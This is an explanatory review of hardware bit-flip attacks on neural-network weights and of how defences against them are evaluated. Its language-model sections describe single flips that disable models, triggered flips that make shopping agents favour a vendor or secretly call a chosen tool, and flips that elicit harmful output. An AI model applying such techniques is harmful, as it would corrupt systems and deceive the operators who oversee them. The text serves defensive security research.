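# Evaluating defences against attacks that corrupt neural-network weights

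## How weight-fault attacks and their defences work

A weight-fault attack damages a working neural network by changing its weights, the numbers learned in training that set how strongly the output of one unit counts in the input of another. An image classifier may have tens of millions of weights, and a large language model has billions. The operator loads them into a computer's memory, where they should stay fixed while the network is in use. An attacker who can flip a few bits of that memory changes some of the weights and therefore the network's outputs. The attack doesn't alter the inputs, and the damage persists across queries until someone restores the weights.

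Interest in these attacks grew after Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, made a standard image classifier's guesses useless by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. Many defences followed, but they work in such different ways that their reported success rates are hard to compare. To see why, it helps to know how a computer stores a weight and how an attacker chooses which bits to flip.

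### How a computer stores a weight

To save memory, engineers often convert a trained network's weights to 8-bit integers, which is called quantization. In the usual encoding, two's complement, the lowest seven bits count for 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the top bit counts for −128. The computer then multiplies the integer by a scale factor that many weights share.

A weight stored as the integer 5 with a scale factor of 0.01 has a real value of 0.05. Its bits are 00000101. If the top bit flips, they become 10000101, which represents −128 + 5 = −123, and the weight changes from 0.05 to −1.23. If the lowest bit flips instead, the integer becomes 4 and the weight becomes 0.04, which should barely affect the network's output. The damage therefore depends heavily on which bit flips, but the format limits it because no single flip can change the integer by more than 128.

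Floating-point formats have a much higher ceiling. They work like scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, a group of bits for the exponent (the power of two) and a group for the mantissa (the digits). The 16-bit format known as FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, and an ordinary value in it equals

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + mantissa/1024).

*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) uses the FP16 weight 0.5 as an example. Its exponent bits are 01110, or 14, and its mantissa is zero, which gives 2^(−1). Flipping the top exponent bit turns 01110 into 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the lowest mantissa bit gives about 0.5005. Trained weights are mostly small, and every FP16 value smaller than 2 in size has a 0 in the top exponent position, so nearly every weight in a network has one bit that would make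 it far larger if flipped. The 32-bit format has the same layout, but with 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*), and the same flip turns 0.5 into roughly 1.7 × 10^38.

### Rowhammer

Attackers can flip bits in memory that they have no permission to write to, and the best-known method is Rowhammer. A computer's main memory, DRAM, stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory rewrites every row many times a second. Each access to a row causes a slight electrical disturbance in the rows beside it. If a program accesses one row often enough between two rewrites, some cells in the neighbouring rows lose so much charge that their bits change. Those rows may belong to another user of the same machine. *RowHammer* (2016), a summary by the researchers who first described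 the effect in 2014, reports that they found it in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

Manufacturers have since changed both memory controllers and chips, as Rowhammer's discoverers recount in *Retrospective* (2023), but newer attacks get past these countermeasures in many products. Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most neural networks, looked safe until recently. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card, eight in all. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA models with error correction switched off. The threat of flipping bits in real hardware is now much less hypothetical than it was when researchers designed most of the existing defences. Even so, only certain cells in a given memory chip will flip, which limits what an attacker can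 do.

### Choosing which bits to flip

Rakin and colleagues' method for choosing the bits, progressive bit search, is still the reference attack in this field. The attacker needs a copy of the network and a small batch of example inputs. From these the attacker computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if a weight or a bit changed slightly. Each round of the search then goes as follows:

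1. Within each layer of the network, rank the bits by the size of their gradient, leaving out those whose flip would lower the loss.
2. Flip the best candidate in one layer, measure the loss, and put the bit back. Do this for every layer in turn.
3. Compare the layers, and keep the one flip that raised the loss most.
4. Start again on the damaged network, until its accuracy has fallen as far as the attacker wants.

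The first step ranks a bit highly when the loss depends strongly on its weight and flipping the bit changes that weight a lot. If w is an 8-bit weight with scale factor s, and L is the loss, then the gradient for its top bit is −128 × s × ∂L/∂w, while for its lowest bit it is only s × ∂L/∂w. The second step tests each candidate flip because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and flipping the top bit changes the weight so much that the prediction can be badly off. Because the search tests only one candidate per layer, a network with twenty layers needs about twenty trials per round, whereas an exhaustive search would need one for each of its millions of bits.

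The search is greedy. It makes the most damaging flip available in each round and never reverses it, so it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set of flips that achieves the attacker's goal. Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, found that a very simple variation did significantly better on some networks. A defence that withstands progressive bit search has therefore been shown to resist one good attack, which may not be the best available.

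### Why a few chosen flips outdo many random ones

Rakin and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 image classifier with 8-bit weights from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 chosen bits. When they flipped 100 bits at random in the same kind of network, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

The arithmetic above partly explains why random flips do less damage than chosen ones. A random flip in an 8-bit weight has a one-in-eight chance of hitting the top bit, and the weight probably matters little. Each unit also adds up hundreds or thousands of weighted inputs, so a few small errors in random directions tend to have little effect on the sum. An attacker chooses flips that hit the high bits of sensitive weights and all push the loss in the same direction, and picks each flip with the earlier ones already applied.

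The damage a flip causes also depends on where it lands in the network. An error near the input passes through every later layer and can grow on the way. Hector and colleagues measured this on ResNet-20, a smaller classifier. About half of the chosen flips landed in the first convolutional layer and the group of layers just after it, and these caused about 73% of the damage. The last group of convolutional layers took 22% of the flips but accounted for under 6% of the damage. In the fully connected networks they also tested, where every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, the most sensitive weights were instead towards the output.

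The first few flips reduce accuracy more than later ones do. One ResNet-20 model fell to 50% accuracy after about 6 flips on average but needed about 21 to reach 11%, which is close to random guessing among ten classes.

All of this concerns weights stored as 8-bit integers. The contrast between chosen and random flips is weaker with floating-point weights, because flipping a single high exponent bit can severely reduce accuracy even if the weight wasn't carefully chosen. Rakin and colleagues noted this in 2019, so they concentrated on quantized networks. The *GPUHammer* experiments later confirmed it on real hardware, where one Rowhammer flip in the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight cut the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%.

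But values like 32,768 are easy to spot and can crash the program, so Guo and colleagues restricted their attack on language models to flips that keep the weight within the normal range of its layer. One flip was usually still enough. In Qwen3-14B, a model with about 14 billion weights, a single flip cut accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 77% to zero. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. A network's size evidently offers little protection, and a defence that looks for values outside the normal range would have missed this attack.

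### Four kinds of defence

**Hardening the model.** The defender retrains the network or caps its units' outputs so that each bit flip does less harm. Hardening works even if nobody detects the attack. However, it usually needs training data and cannot restore the original weights, as *SANAI* (2026), a proposal for protecting stored weights, points out.

In an integrity check, the defender looks for signs of tampering while the network runs, most often by comparing checksums. A checksum is a short number computed from a group of weights. The defender computes it while the weights are known to be clean, stores it safely, and recomputes it later to see whether the two values match.

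The simplest checksum is a sum. Suppose a group holds the integers 5, −3, 12 and 7, which add up to 21. If the top bit of the 5 flips, that weight becomes −123, the sum becomes −107, and the mismatch reveals the attack. But if the top bit of the −3 also flips, that weight becomes 125, the two changes of 128 cancel, and the sum is 21 again. Practical schemes use checksums that are harder to keep unchanged in this way. Even a very good checksum covers only the weights included in it, and a mismatch reveals that the group has changed but not what the old values were.

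Other checks monitor the computation rather than the weights. *BARE-AI* (2026) uses performance monitors built into the chip and detects up to 98% of attacks on image models. It detects attacks less reliably when they flip low mantissa bits, which changes a weight only slightly.

**Restoring corrupted weights.** The defender replaces damaged values with correct ones, which requires extra information about the correct values. The most direct source is a golden copy, a clean backup kept where the attacker cannot reach it, such as a protected area of the processor. A golden copy of every weight doubles the storage, so designers look for methods that need less. *SANAI* stores error-correcting information inside the bits of the weights themselves. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) describes keeping several copies of each sign bit and taking a majority vote. Only a tiny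 share of sign bits proved catastrophic when flipped, so the paper also suggests protecting just those, which avoids most of the overhead but depends on identifying the right bits.

**Planting decoys.** The defender makes a few places in the network attractive to the attacker's search, then guards them closely. In *NeuroPots*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023) do this with honey neurons, units made deliberately sensitive so that their outgoing weights have unusually large gradients. They chose decoys because they considered natural weak points too scattered to guard. When they attacked an ordinary ResNet-20 three times with different example inputs, no layer received a flip in all three attacks. Decoys alone don't protect the network, so *NeuroPots* combines them with checksums to find the faults and a golden copy of the decoy weights to repair them.

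### Noticing an attack and undoing it

Defences often combine detection with recovery, but they can detect an attack without fully repairing the damage. In an invented example, a classifier labels 92% of its test images correctly until an attacker flips one bit in each of four weights, which reduces accuracy to 15%. The operator has checksums for all of the weights but, to save space, a golden copy of only half of them. The checksums reveal the attack immediately, but only three of the damaged weights are in the half with a backup. The operator restores those three, and accuracy recovers only to 58%.

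Suppose a second operator runs the same classifier without checksums or backups but has hardened it by capping the values its units pass on. The same four flips lower its accuracy from 92% to 85%, and the operator doesn't know that anyone is tampering with the machine. The second defence failed to detect the attack, which the first did detect, but it left the classifier far more accurate.

Error-correcting memory on workstation GPUs shows the same split in a real product. It stores extra check bits with every 16 bytes of data. If one bit in a block flips, the hardware repairs it and records the event only in a counter. If two bits flip, the hardware detects the error but cannot repair it, and the GPU stops work until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues' *GPUThor* experiments caused about one such failure an hour on the NVIDIA A6000 with error correction switched on. Each failure would have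 stopped the GPU, so an attacker who only wanted to interrupt the service would have succeeded. Three flips in one block can be worse, because the hardware may "correct" the wrong bit and pass on the corrupted data without raising an alarm.

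## What the attacker wants, can reach and can flip

The result of any test depends on the attacker the testers had in mind. A halted GPU, for example, is a success only for an attacker who wanted an outage. Researchers state their assumptions about the attacker in a threat model, which covers what the attacker wants, how they reach the memory, what they know about the network, and their fault budget, meaning how many bits they can flip and where. A full threat model also covers what the attacker knows about the defence.

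### Goals for image classifiers

The attacker usually wants to make the classifier useless. Most studies follow Rakin and colleagues and flip bits until accuracy is close to random guessing. On CIFAR-10, a common test set of small photographs in ten classes, they stop at 11%.

*BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a defence for networks compiled into standalone programs, sets the attacker a much easier task. An attack succeeds if it lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points without crashing the program or setting off the defence. One of the paper's simulated attackers chose the least damaging flips that would succeed. It succeeded every time on ten unprotected networks, but average accuracy fell only from just under 90% to about 80%. The same attacks would have counted as failures if the goal had been to reduce the networks to random guessing.

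The choice of goal can also change which attack looks strongest. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) compared its attack, CoarseHammer, with three earlier ones on six classifiers and four simulated grades of memory. When the goal was to reduce the network to random guessing, CoarseHammer did best in all 24 combinations. When the goal was to remove a tenth of the network's accuracy, DeepHammer, a 2020 attack that carries out progressive bit search with Rowhammer, did better in four of them.

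Other attackers want control over the outputs. In a targeted attack, certain inputs get a wrong label of the attacker's choice and the rest keep their usual labels. A backdoor is a targeted attack with a trigger, such as a small pattern that the attacker adds to an image. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) installed backdoors in floating-point classifiers by flipping a single bit. The backdoors had an average success rate of 99.6%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by only 0.06% on average, so an operator who monitored accuracy would probably not notice the attack.

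### Goals for language models

Attackers have more possible goals with language models. The simplest is still to make the model collapse. Guo and colleagues' single-flip attack, *SBFA*, pushed models below chance on multiple-choice tests. They reported the most damaging of three runs, each scored on 100 questions, so their figures show what a persistent attacker can achieve, and a typical attempt may do less damage.

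Users soon notice a model that has collapsed. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) instead makes a model give false answers to particular questions. In the paper's example, the model names William Henry Harrison as the first US president but answers unrelated questions correctly. The attack's search favours flips that make the chosen words more probable and penalises flips that worsen the model's performance on ordinary test material. It makes at most 50 flips. The paper also describes PrisonBreak, an earlier attack that got models to produce harmful content with fewer than 25 flips.

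**Endless generation.** A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and stops when it picks a special end token. In *BitHydra*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) flipped bits only in the row of weights that produces the end token's score. The scores of all other tokens stay the same, so the ratio of probabilities between any two of them doesn't change either. The model keeps writing fairly normal text but rarely stops. One to four flips were enough on all ten models they tested. On Llama3-8B, one flip made the output for every test prompt run to the length limit.

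Earlier attacks on running costs relied on specially written prompts, so the attacker paid for the long replies. Flipped weights affect every user, and the users and the provider pay. Lin and colleagues' *Groundhog* attack has the same aim but works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. A small group of experts handles the end token, and the attacker flips router bits so that the model stops using those experts. When the researchers switched them off directly, without flipping bits, outputs grew by an average of 5,912% on four models. That figure is an upper limit for the bit-flip version. It also depends on the test, because the researchers capped replies at 1,024 tokens, and a one-word answer that reaches the cap grows by a far larger percentage than a long summary.

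**Hijacked agents.** An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps and uses outside tools. In *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) allowed the attacker 50 bit flips to make a shopping agent recommend a chosen vendor whenever a trigger word such as "sneakers" appeared. The attack worked on 92.6% to 99.2% of inputs, depending on the model, when the trigger was in the user's request, and on 22.2% to 94.4% when it was in text the agent collected during the task, such as a list of products. The researchers attribute the drop to the trigger getting lost in the collected text, which can be more than seven times as long as the request.

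They also made agents call a chosen tool while still giving the same final answer. This worked on 67.3% to 100% of inputs with the trigger. An operator who checked only the agent's answers would miss it, as would any defence test that measured only accuracy.

Wang and colleagues use "attack success rate" for these percentages, which are shares of inputs. For accuracy attacks, the same term usually means the share of separate attacks that reached their goal. A rate of 98% can therefore mean that one set of flips works on 98 of 100 triggered inputs or that 98 of 100 attacks succeeded, so the two kinds of rate shouldn't be compared directly.

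### Why "flips until random guessing" is a poor yardstick

The number of flips needed to reach random guessing can be misleading, even among papers with the same goal. Hector and colleagues trained a VGG-11 classifier on CIFAR-10, attacked it five times with different example images, and recorded how many flips it took to push accuracy below each of four levels.

| Accuracy reached | Average flips | Standard deviation |
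|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 14.2 | 4.2 |
| 11% | 72.0 | 36.0 |

The attacker needed about 14 flips to reduce the network's accuracy to 25%, and another 58 to reduce it to 11%. Four-fifths of the flips therefore came when the classifier was already wrong three times out of four. Hector and colleagues question why a real attacker would continue past that point. The attacks also vary most in this last stretch, and other trained copies of the same network varied widely too.

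A defence can look good on this measure without helping much. Suppose it has no effect on the first 14 flips but doubles the number needed after that, from 58 to 116. The total rises from 72 to 130, and a paper could report that the attacker needs 80% more flips. But the classifier's accuracy would still be 25% after 14 flips, the same as without the defence.

Hector and colleagues recommend giving the attacker a fixed budget, or at least reporting several graded goals like those in the table. They point out that papers rarely state a maximum number of flips, although every real method of causing faults has one. With a fixed budget, an evaluation measures how much accuracy is left after, say, 10 flips, which is closer to what an operator wants to know.

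A single budget can still favour one side. Wang and colleagues gave every attack on their agents 50 flips, then raised the limit to 100 on one model to see whether the weaker attacks would catch up. They didn't, and the strongest attack had levelled off at around 40 flips. Results at several budgets are much more informative than results at one. The budgets also need some connection to what an attacker can do to real memory.

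### How the attacker reaches the weights

Most papers assume that the attacker rents space on the same machine as the victim, as cloud customers do, and runs an ordinary program there without special permissions. The operating system divides memory into pages, usually of 4 KiB, and places each page in a physical slot of the same size called a frame. A Rowhammer attack then takes three steps:

1. **Find weak cells.** The attacker hammers their own memory and records which cells flip. Chen and colleagues estimated from a trial on real memory that searching 256 MB takes about 17.5 hours.
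2. **Place the victim's data on them.** The attacker gives up a frame with a weak cell in the right position just before the victim's program asks for memory, so that the operating system puts a page of the network there.
3. **Hammer the neighbouring rows** until the cell flips.

The second step is often the hardest, because the attacker has to know which page holds which weights. DeepHammer solves this by opening the victim's model file, which requires read permission. Keeping model files private therefore blocks this version of the attack, but not all the others.

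Attackers also differ in what they know about the network. Progressive bit search needs a complete copy of it. Lin and colleagues argue in *Groundhog* that this is realistic for language models because many providers serve models whose weights anyone can download. It is less realistic when a company trains its own network or keeps adjusting a public one. In that case the attack chain, the attacker's ordered list of bits to flip, may be out of date before the first flip. Other attacks use partial knowledge, such as B3FA, from 2024, which Abumandour and colleagues tested with 90% of the weight bits known.

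### Which bits will flip

A memory cell that flips under hammering usually flips in only one direction. A cell that can only change from 0 to 1 is useless to the attacker if the weight already has a 1 there. Chen and colleagues built their simulations for *BITSHIELD* from a survey of 40 DDR4 memory modules, in which about half of the weak cells flipped in each direction.

The number of weak cells varied enormously between modules. The simulations cover five platforms, four based on manufacturers' averages and the fifth on the most vulnerable module in the survey. In the table below, the first column of figures comes from the survey. The others are calculated from it for a 256 MB search area of 65,536 frames, assuming that the weak cells are spread evenly and that half flip from 0 to 1 and half from 1 to 0.

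| Platform | Weak cells per million | Weak cells in 256 MB | Expected frames that can flip one given bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Micron) | 0.16 | 340 | 0.005 |
| B (Hynix) | 0.39 | 840 | 0.01 |
| C (Kingston) | 3.04 | 6,500 | 0.1 |
| D (Samsung) | 26.40 | 57,000 | 0.9 |
| E (most vulnerable) | 64.54 | 139,000 | 2.1 |

An attacker who needs one particular bit can expect to find about two suitable frames on platform E, but has about a 1 in 200 chance of finding even one on platform A.

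Flipping two bits in the same page is much harder, because a page occupies only one frame, which must have weak cells in both positions. Even on platform E, the chance of finding such a frame is about 1 in 15,000. DeepHammer therefore flips at most one bit per page. This limit rules out many attack chains that would be very effective in theory, since the most sensitive weights of a layer may be stored close together.

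An attack that needs many exact bit flips is almost certain to fail on memory with few weak cells. Abumandour and colleagues calculated the odds for a module with 0.01 weak cells per million and a search area of 1 GiB. The chance of placing one exact bit is 0.26%. Progressive bit search needs an average of 28 exact bits on a ResNet-20, and the chance of placing all 28 is about 2 in 10^113, even with every bit in a separate page.

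### When simulated memory misleads

Most researchers flip the bits in software, because real Rowhammer experiments are slow and tie the results to one machine. A simulation can exaggerate the threat. Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker always managed to place the victim's data on the chosen frame and could reuse each weak frame without limit, because they wanted to test their defence under the worst conditions. Surviving such an attacker is good evidence for a defence, but the same assumptions would overstate the danger to an unprotected network on ordinary hardware. Real hammering can also flip bits that the attacker didn't intend to change, and may crash the program.

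A simulation can also make a defence look better than it is if the simulated attacker chooses bits before checking which of them will flip, because the memory, rather than the defence, may be what stops the attack. In Abumandour and colleagues' comparison, an attacker who used plain progressive bit search this way never reduced any network to random guessing, at any grade of memory. DeepHammer searches only among bits that the memory can flip, so its flips succeeded, and on the two best grades of memory it made more successful flips than CoarseHammer.

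The hardware an evaluation assumes may also be out of date. *BITSHIELD* relies on a survey of DDR4, but attacks also work on the newer DDR5, which was supposed to be safer. Guo and colleagues recount in *TFL* that the first successful attack on DDR5 worked on only one of ten modules, while a later one, Phoenix, produced flips reliably.

Attacks on GPUs have advanced even faster. According to Lin and colleagues, the four Rowhammer attacks on GPUs before *GPUThor* caused only tens of flips per memory bank, and error correction was enough to stop them. With error correction off, they measured much higher rates, which work out at roughly 8 to 45 flips per million bits. These rates fall between those of platforms C and E, so the upper half of the simulated range is now a reasonable guide to these GPUs as well.

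The *GPUThor* attackers got past error correction and gained full control of the host computer, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). An attacker with that much access can overwrite the weights directly, so a defence can't assume that the attacker is limited to a fixed number of bit flips. The attacker could also alter checksums and backups in ordinary memory, so a defence could rely only on those that the operating system itself cannot change.

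### Weights in memory, files and program code

An attacker can corrupt more than a network's weights. Software that converts a network to 8-bit integers usually leaves some small groups of numbers in a more precise format, so an evaluation of an "8-bit model" has to specify whether the attacker can flip those too. Guo and colleagues ran *SBFA* on such models twice, first flipping only 8-bit weights and then allowing flips in everything stored. When only 8-bit weights could be flipped, Gemma3-12B needed five flips to fall to 4% on a general-knowledge test, and they found no single flip that took it below chance. When everything stored could be flipped, one flip took it to zero, and they found 22 bits that could each push it below chance. They consider the second setting more realistic because a deployed model contains all of these numbers.

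An attacker can also corrupt a model before the program loads it. When a program reads a file, the operating system keeps a copy in memory to speed up later reads. *BitHydra* (Yan et al.) explains that if the attacker flips bits in that copy, the next program to open the file gets the damaged version, while the file on disk stays clean. A defence that computes its checksums when the model loads would record the damaged weights as correct, and every later check would pass. Checksums computed at training time would catch the change.

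A model file contains more than weights, so a checksum that covers only the weights would miss damage to other parts, such as the header. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) flipped single bits in different parts of GGUF files, a popular format for language models. Flips in the header or the descriptive data reduced accuracy to zero, probably because the file no longer loaded properly. Flips in the weights had more varied effects, including factual errors and harmful replies. The researchers relied partly on a panel of AI judges to classify these effects, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the difference between the regions is plausible.

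**Program code.** A deep-learning compiler turns a trained network into a standalone program, with the network's structure written out as machine instructions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, attacked those instructions instead of the weights. In 16 compiled networks, they found an average of 16,599 bits per network that could each ruin it if flipped.

A flipped instruction can do this much damage because it affects every calculation that uses it. In an example from *BITSHIELD*, one flip replaces an instruction that copies a value with two shorter instructions that end the current function. The program then skips the rest of that layer's calculation. If this happens in the final layer, the network may give the same answer to every input.

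Chen and colleagues then tried the attack on a real computer with DDR4 memory. Over five attacks on each of nine compiled networks, they needed 1.4 flips on average to reduce accuracy to random guessing, and none of the attacks crashed the program. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers makes weight attacks much harder, but it hardly helped against this one, which needed between 1.4 and 1.6 flips for the three networks stored that way.

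The attacker didn't know the victim's weights, but networks with the same structure compile to much the same code, whatever they have learned. The attacker trained ten networks with the victim's structure on made-up data, compiled them, and looked for bits that did serious damage in all ten when flipped. About 70% of those bits also worked on the victim, compared with 2% of bits picked at random. The search took about 41 hours per network, but its results apply to any victim with the same structure.

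A weight checksum can't detect an attack on the program's code, because the weights haven't changed. The check is also code, and a single bit flip can make the program skip it. Most weight defences weren't designed to stop such attacks, but anyone claiming to protect "the model" should specify whether that includes the program.

The result applies most directly to compiled networks on ordinary processors. Networks that run in a framework such as PyTorch are harder to attack in this way, but they still rely on shared program libraries. Abumandour and colleagues describe a 2024 attack, FrameFlip, that flips bits in one of these libraries.

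### An attack without knowledge of the weights

CoarseHammer (Abumandour and colleagues, late 2026) shows that attackers can corrupt a model's stored numbers without changing its weights. It targets the small groups of numbers that stay in a precise format. In an image classifier, these are mainly the biases, the constants that each unit adds to its weighted sum. Software often stores a bias as a 32-bit integer. With a scale factor of s, flipping bit k, counting from 0, changes the bias by s × 2^k, and k can be as high as 31, compared with 7 in an 8-bit weight.

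Flipping one random bit among the high-precision numbers of a ResNet-18 lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points. For a random flip among the 8-bit weights, the median loss was zero. The attacker therefore doesn't need to search for the best bit. They only need to know the network's structure, from which they can work out the size of each group of numbers and the order in which the program loads the groups.

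This also removes most of the difficulty with placement, because a frame is useful if it has a weak cell under any of the target bits. Suppose the attacker has searched m frames, each cell is weak with probability p, and the target bits number L in total, spread over C pages. The chance that at least one target bit can flip is then

1 − (1 − p)^(mL/C).

For one exact bit, the chance is only about m × p. On the very good module described earlier, with 0.01 weak cells per million, the chance rises from 0.26% to between 95% and 100%, depending on the network. In simulated attacks on such memory, CoarseHammer reduced the network to random guessing in up to 84% of runs, while the three older attacks never did.

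The attack was also tested on a real server, where the network's weights loaded into different places each time. The attacker placed 32 weak frames where the weights were likely to end up and hammered all of them. Median accuracy fell to within 2.2 percentage points of random guessing on all ten models, four of which were language models. Fewer than 3% of attacks crashed the program. Attacks using fewer frames were less reliable. With only four frames, an average of 0.2 flips landed in DenseNet121, one of the classifiers, so most attempts on it did nothing. The server's memory was fairly weak, with about 37 weak cells per million.

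Two existing defences did little to stop the attack. Ranger, which caps the values that each layer passes on, did not change the success rate on any of the six classifiers, because 8-bit networks already cap their values at nearly the same points. Aegis takes the network's output from a randomly chosen layer, so that damage to one layer affects only some of the outputs. It raised the median number of flips needed to attack a ResNet-18 from four to six.

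Many other defences protect only the weights. Even if a checksum covers 99.8% of a network's stored bits, the attacker can flip only bits in the remaining 0.2%. The researchers didn't test *NeuroPots*, but its decoys attract attackers who follow gradients, and this attacker doesn't use them.

CoarseHammer only works if the precise numbers are in ordinary memory. Some specialised chips keep them in on-chip memory, which Rowhammer cannot reach. The numbers also make up less than 0.04% of the stored bits in the language models, so a defence could keep a golden copy of all of them with almost no extra storage, provided its designers remember to include them.

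## Detection rate: what counts as noticing an attack

A defence's detection rate is the share of attacked models that it correctly flags. Liu and colleagues use this definition in *NeuroPots*, where they generated 50 attack chains for each network and each kind of attack. Each chain produced one attacked model, so each miss lowers the rate by two percentage points. The number of flips in a chain doesn't affect how the model is counted, because one alarm is enough to flag it.

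Other papers count bit flips, groups of weights or single inferences (runs of the network on one input). Suppose two defences each face ten attacks of ten flips each. Defence A finds nine flips in every attack. Defence B finds every flip in nine attacks and none in the tenth. Both find 90% of the flips, but A detects all ten attacks and B only nine.

Counting detections per inference instead of per model can make a bigger difference. If a check flags 10% of an attacked model's answers, its detection rate per inference is 10%. But if the answers are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in 50 answers is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. The detection rate per model therefore depends on how long the testers let the model run. Running it for longer may not help against a backdoor if nobody uses the trigger.

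### A 96.1% that counts flips

*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) reports a detection ratio of 96.1% for ten-flip attacks on a ResNet-18. This is the share of flips that the check found across 100 attacks, an average of 9.6 out of 10, rather than the share of attacks it noticed. About 39 of the 1,000 flips escaped. An attack goes unnoticed only if all ten of its flips escape, so the check missed at most three attacks and quite possibly none.

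The check divides each layer's 8-bit weights into groups, adds up the integers in each group, and keeps two bits of the sum M as a signature:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2  and  S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2.

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. Flipping a weight's top bit changes M by 128, so S_B changes after any odd number of top-bit flips in the group. Two flips in the same direction change M by 256, which changes S_A. Two flips in opposite directions cancel, as they do in a plain sum.

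A secret key determines which weights have their signs reversed before the addition, which makes such pairs hard to plan. If the key reverses the −3 in the earlier group of 5, −3, 12 and 7, the clean sum is 5 + 3 + 12 + 7 = 27, and both signature bits are 0. If the top bits of the 5 and the −3 then flip, the weights become −123 and 125, and the sum becomes −123 − 125 + 12 + 7 = −229. S_A is now 1, so the check detects a pair of flips that a plain sum would miss. The key also makes the check miss some pairs that a plain sum would detect, but the attacker doesn't know which.

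The scheme also spreads neighbouring weights over different groups, because an attack may hit several weights close together. Without this step, the check found only about 7 flips in 10 on a ResNet-20 with 64 weights per group.

Flips below the top bit probably explain many of the misses on ResNet-18. Li and colleagues recorded which bits were flipped in 100 attacks of ten flips each, and 87 of the 1,000 flips were below the top bit. Flipping the second-highest bit changes M by 64, which alters the signature only about half the time. If most of the 87 flips were in that bit, they would account for roughly 40 misses.

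A separate test measured how often a whole attack escaped detection. The researchers flipped ten random top bits in a small layer of 512 weights in each of a million trials. The check missed the attack about once in 100,000 trials with groups of 32 weights, and about once in a million with groups of 16. The second rate rests on about one miss. Real attackers also don't choose their flips at random, so neither rate should be applied directly to attacks on a full-size network.

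Counting flips still makes sense for this defence because its repair step acts only on groups that the check has flagged, so any flip the check misses stays in the model.

### Exact checks see only what they cover

A checksum of this sort is an exact check. The same weights always give the same signature, so the check raises no alarm on a clean model unless something has damaged the signature itself. An exact check can miss an attack because the changes cancel or because they fall outside the part of the model it covers.

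Better checksums make cancellation rare. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, use a hash, which mixes the weights together more thoroughly than a sum does. It needs a table T that contains the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. The computer goes through a layer's weights in a secret order and updates a running value h with each weight x:

h_new = T(h_old ⊕ x).

The operation ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Since no number appears twice in T, changing one weight always changes h, and the difference carries through to the end. The hash therefore detects every change to a single weight in the layers it covers. If several weights in a layer change, a later change has a 1/256 chance, or about 0.4%, of undoing the effect of an earlier one.

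Javaheripi and Koushanfar report a 100% detection rate with no false alarms, in some cases after hashing only one layer. That result depends heavily on which layers the attacks change, because the check can't detect a bit flip in a layer it doesn't hash. *SANAI* has a similar limit, since it protects only the highest bits in the most sensitive layers, which hold 20% to 40% of the weights.

A defender can also check whether the model's output matches a stored copy exactly. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a fixed test input of about 200 tokens, lets it generate one token, and compares the numbers behind that choice with those stored from the clean model. Any difference raises an alarm. On one 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, the check found more than 97% of 500,000 random single flips. Each flip was tested separately, so the detection rate per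 flip is the same as the rate per attacked model. The missed flips presumably didn't change the output for that test input, but they might change it for others. The method will raise false alarms unless the clean model produces exactly the same numbers every time.

### Checking behaviour for unusual patterns

Statistical checks measure a model's normal operation and flag large deviations from it. They can detect damage in parts of the model that no checksum covers, but they can also miss attacks and raise alarms on clean models. The single bit flips that Guo and colleagues found keep weights within the normal range, so checking for unusual weight values would miss them. Some checks therefore examine what the network computes.

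*BITSHIELD*, the defence for compiled networks by Chen and colleagues, checks each inference as follows:

1. The network processes the input and gives each class a probability. Call the list of probabilities y.
2. The check compares y with u, a uniform guess that gives every class the same probability. It measures the distance between them as D = Σ uᵢ log(uᵢ/yᵢ), which is zero if the network is only guessing.
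3. It works backwards from D to the weights of the last layer and calculates the gradient, which gives the rate at which D would change with each weight.
4. It adds up the sizes of these gradients, ignoring their signs, to get a single number, G.
5. It raises an alarm if G is outside the normal range.

To set the range, the defender calculates G for every training input and records the minimum, average and maximum. The limits are then

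lower limit = minimum − e × (average − minimum)
upper limit = maximum + e × (maximum − average),

where e is a margin that the defender chooses, normally 0.3. If the three recorded values were 150, 300 and 400, the range would run from 105 to 430.

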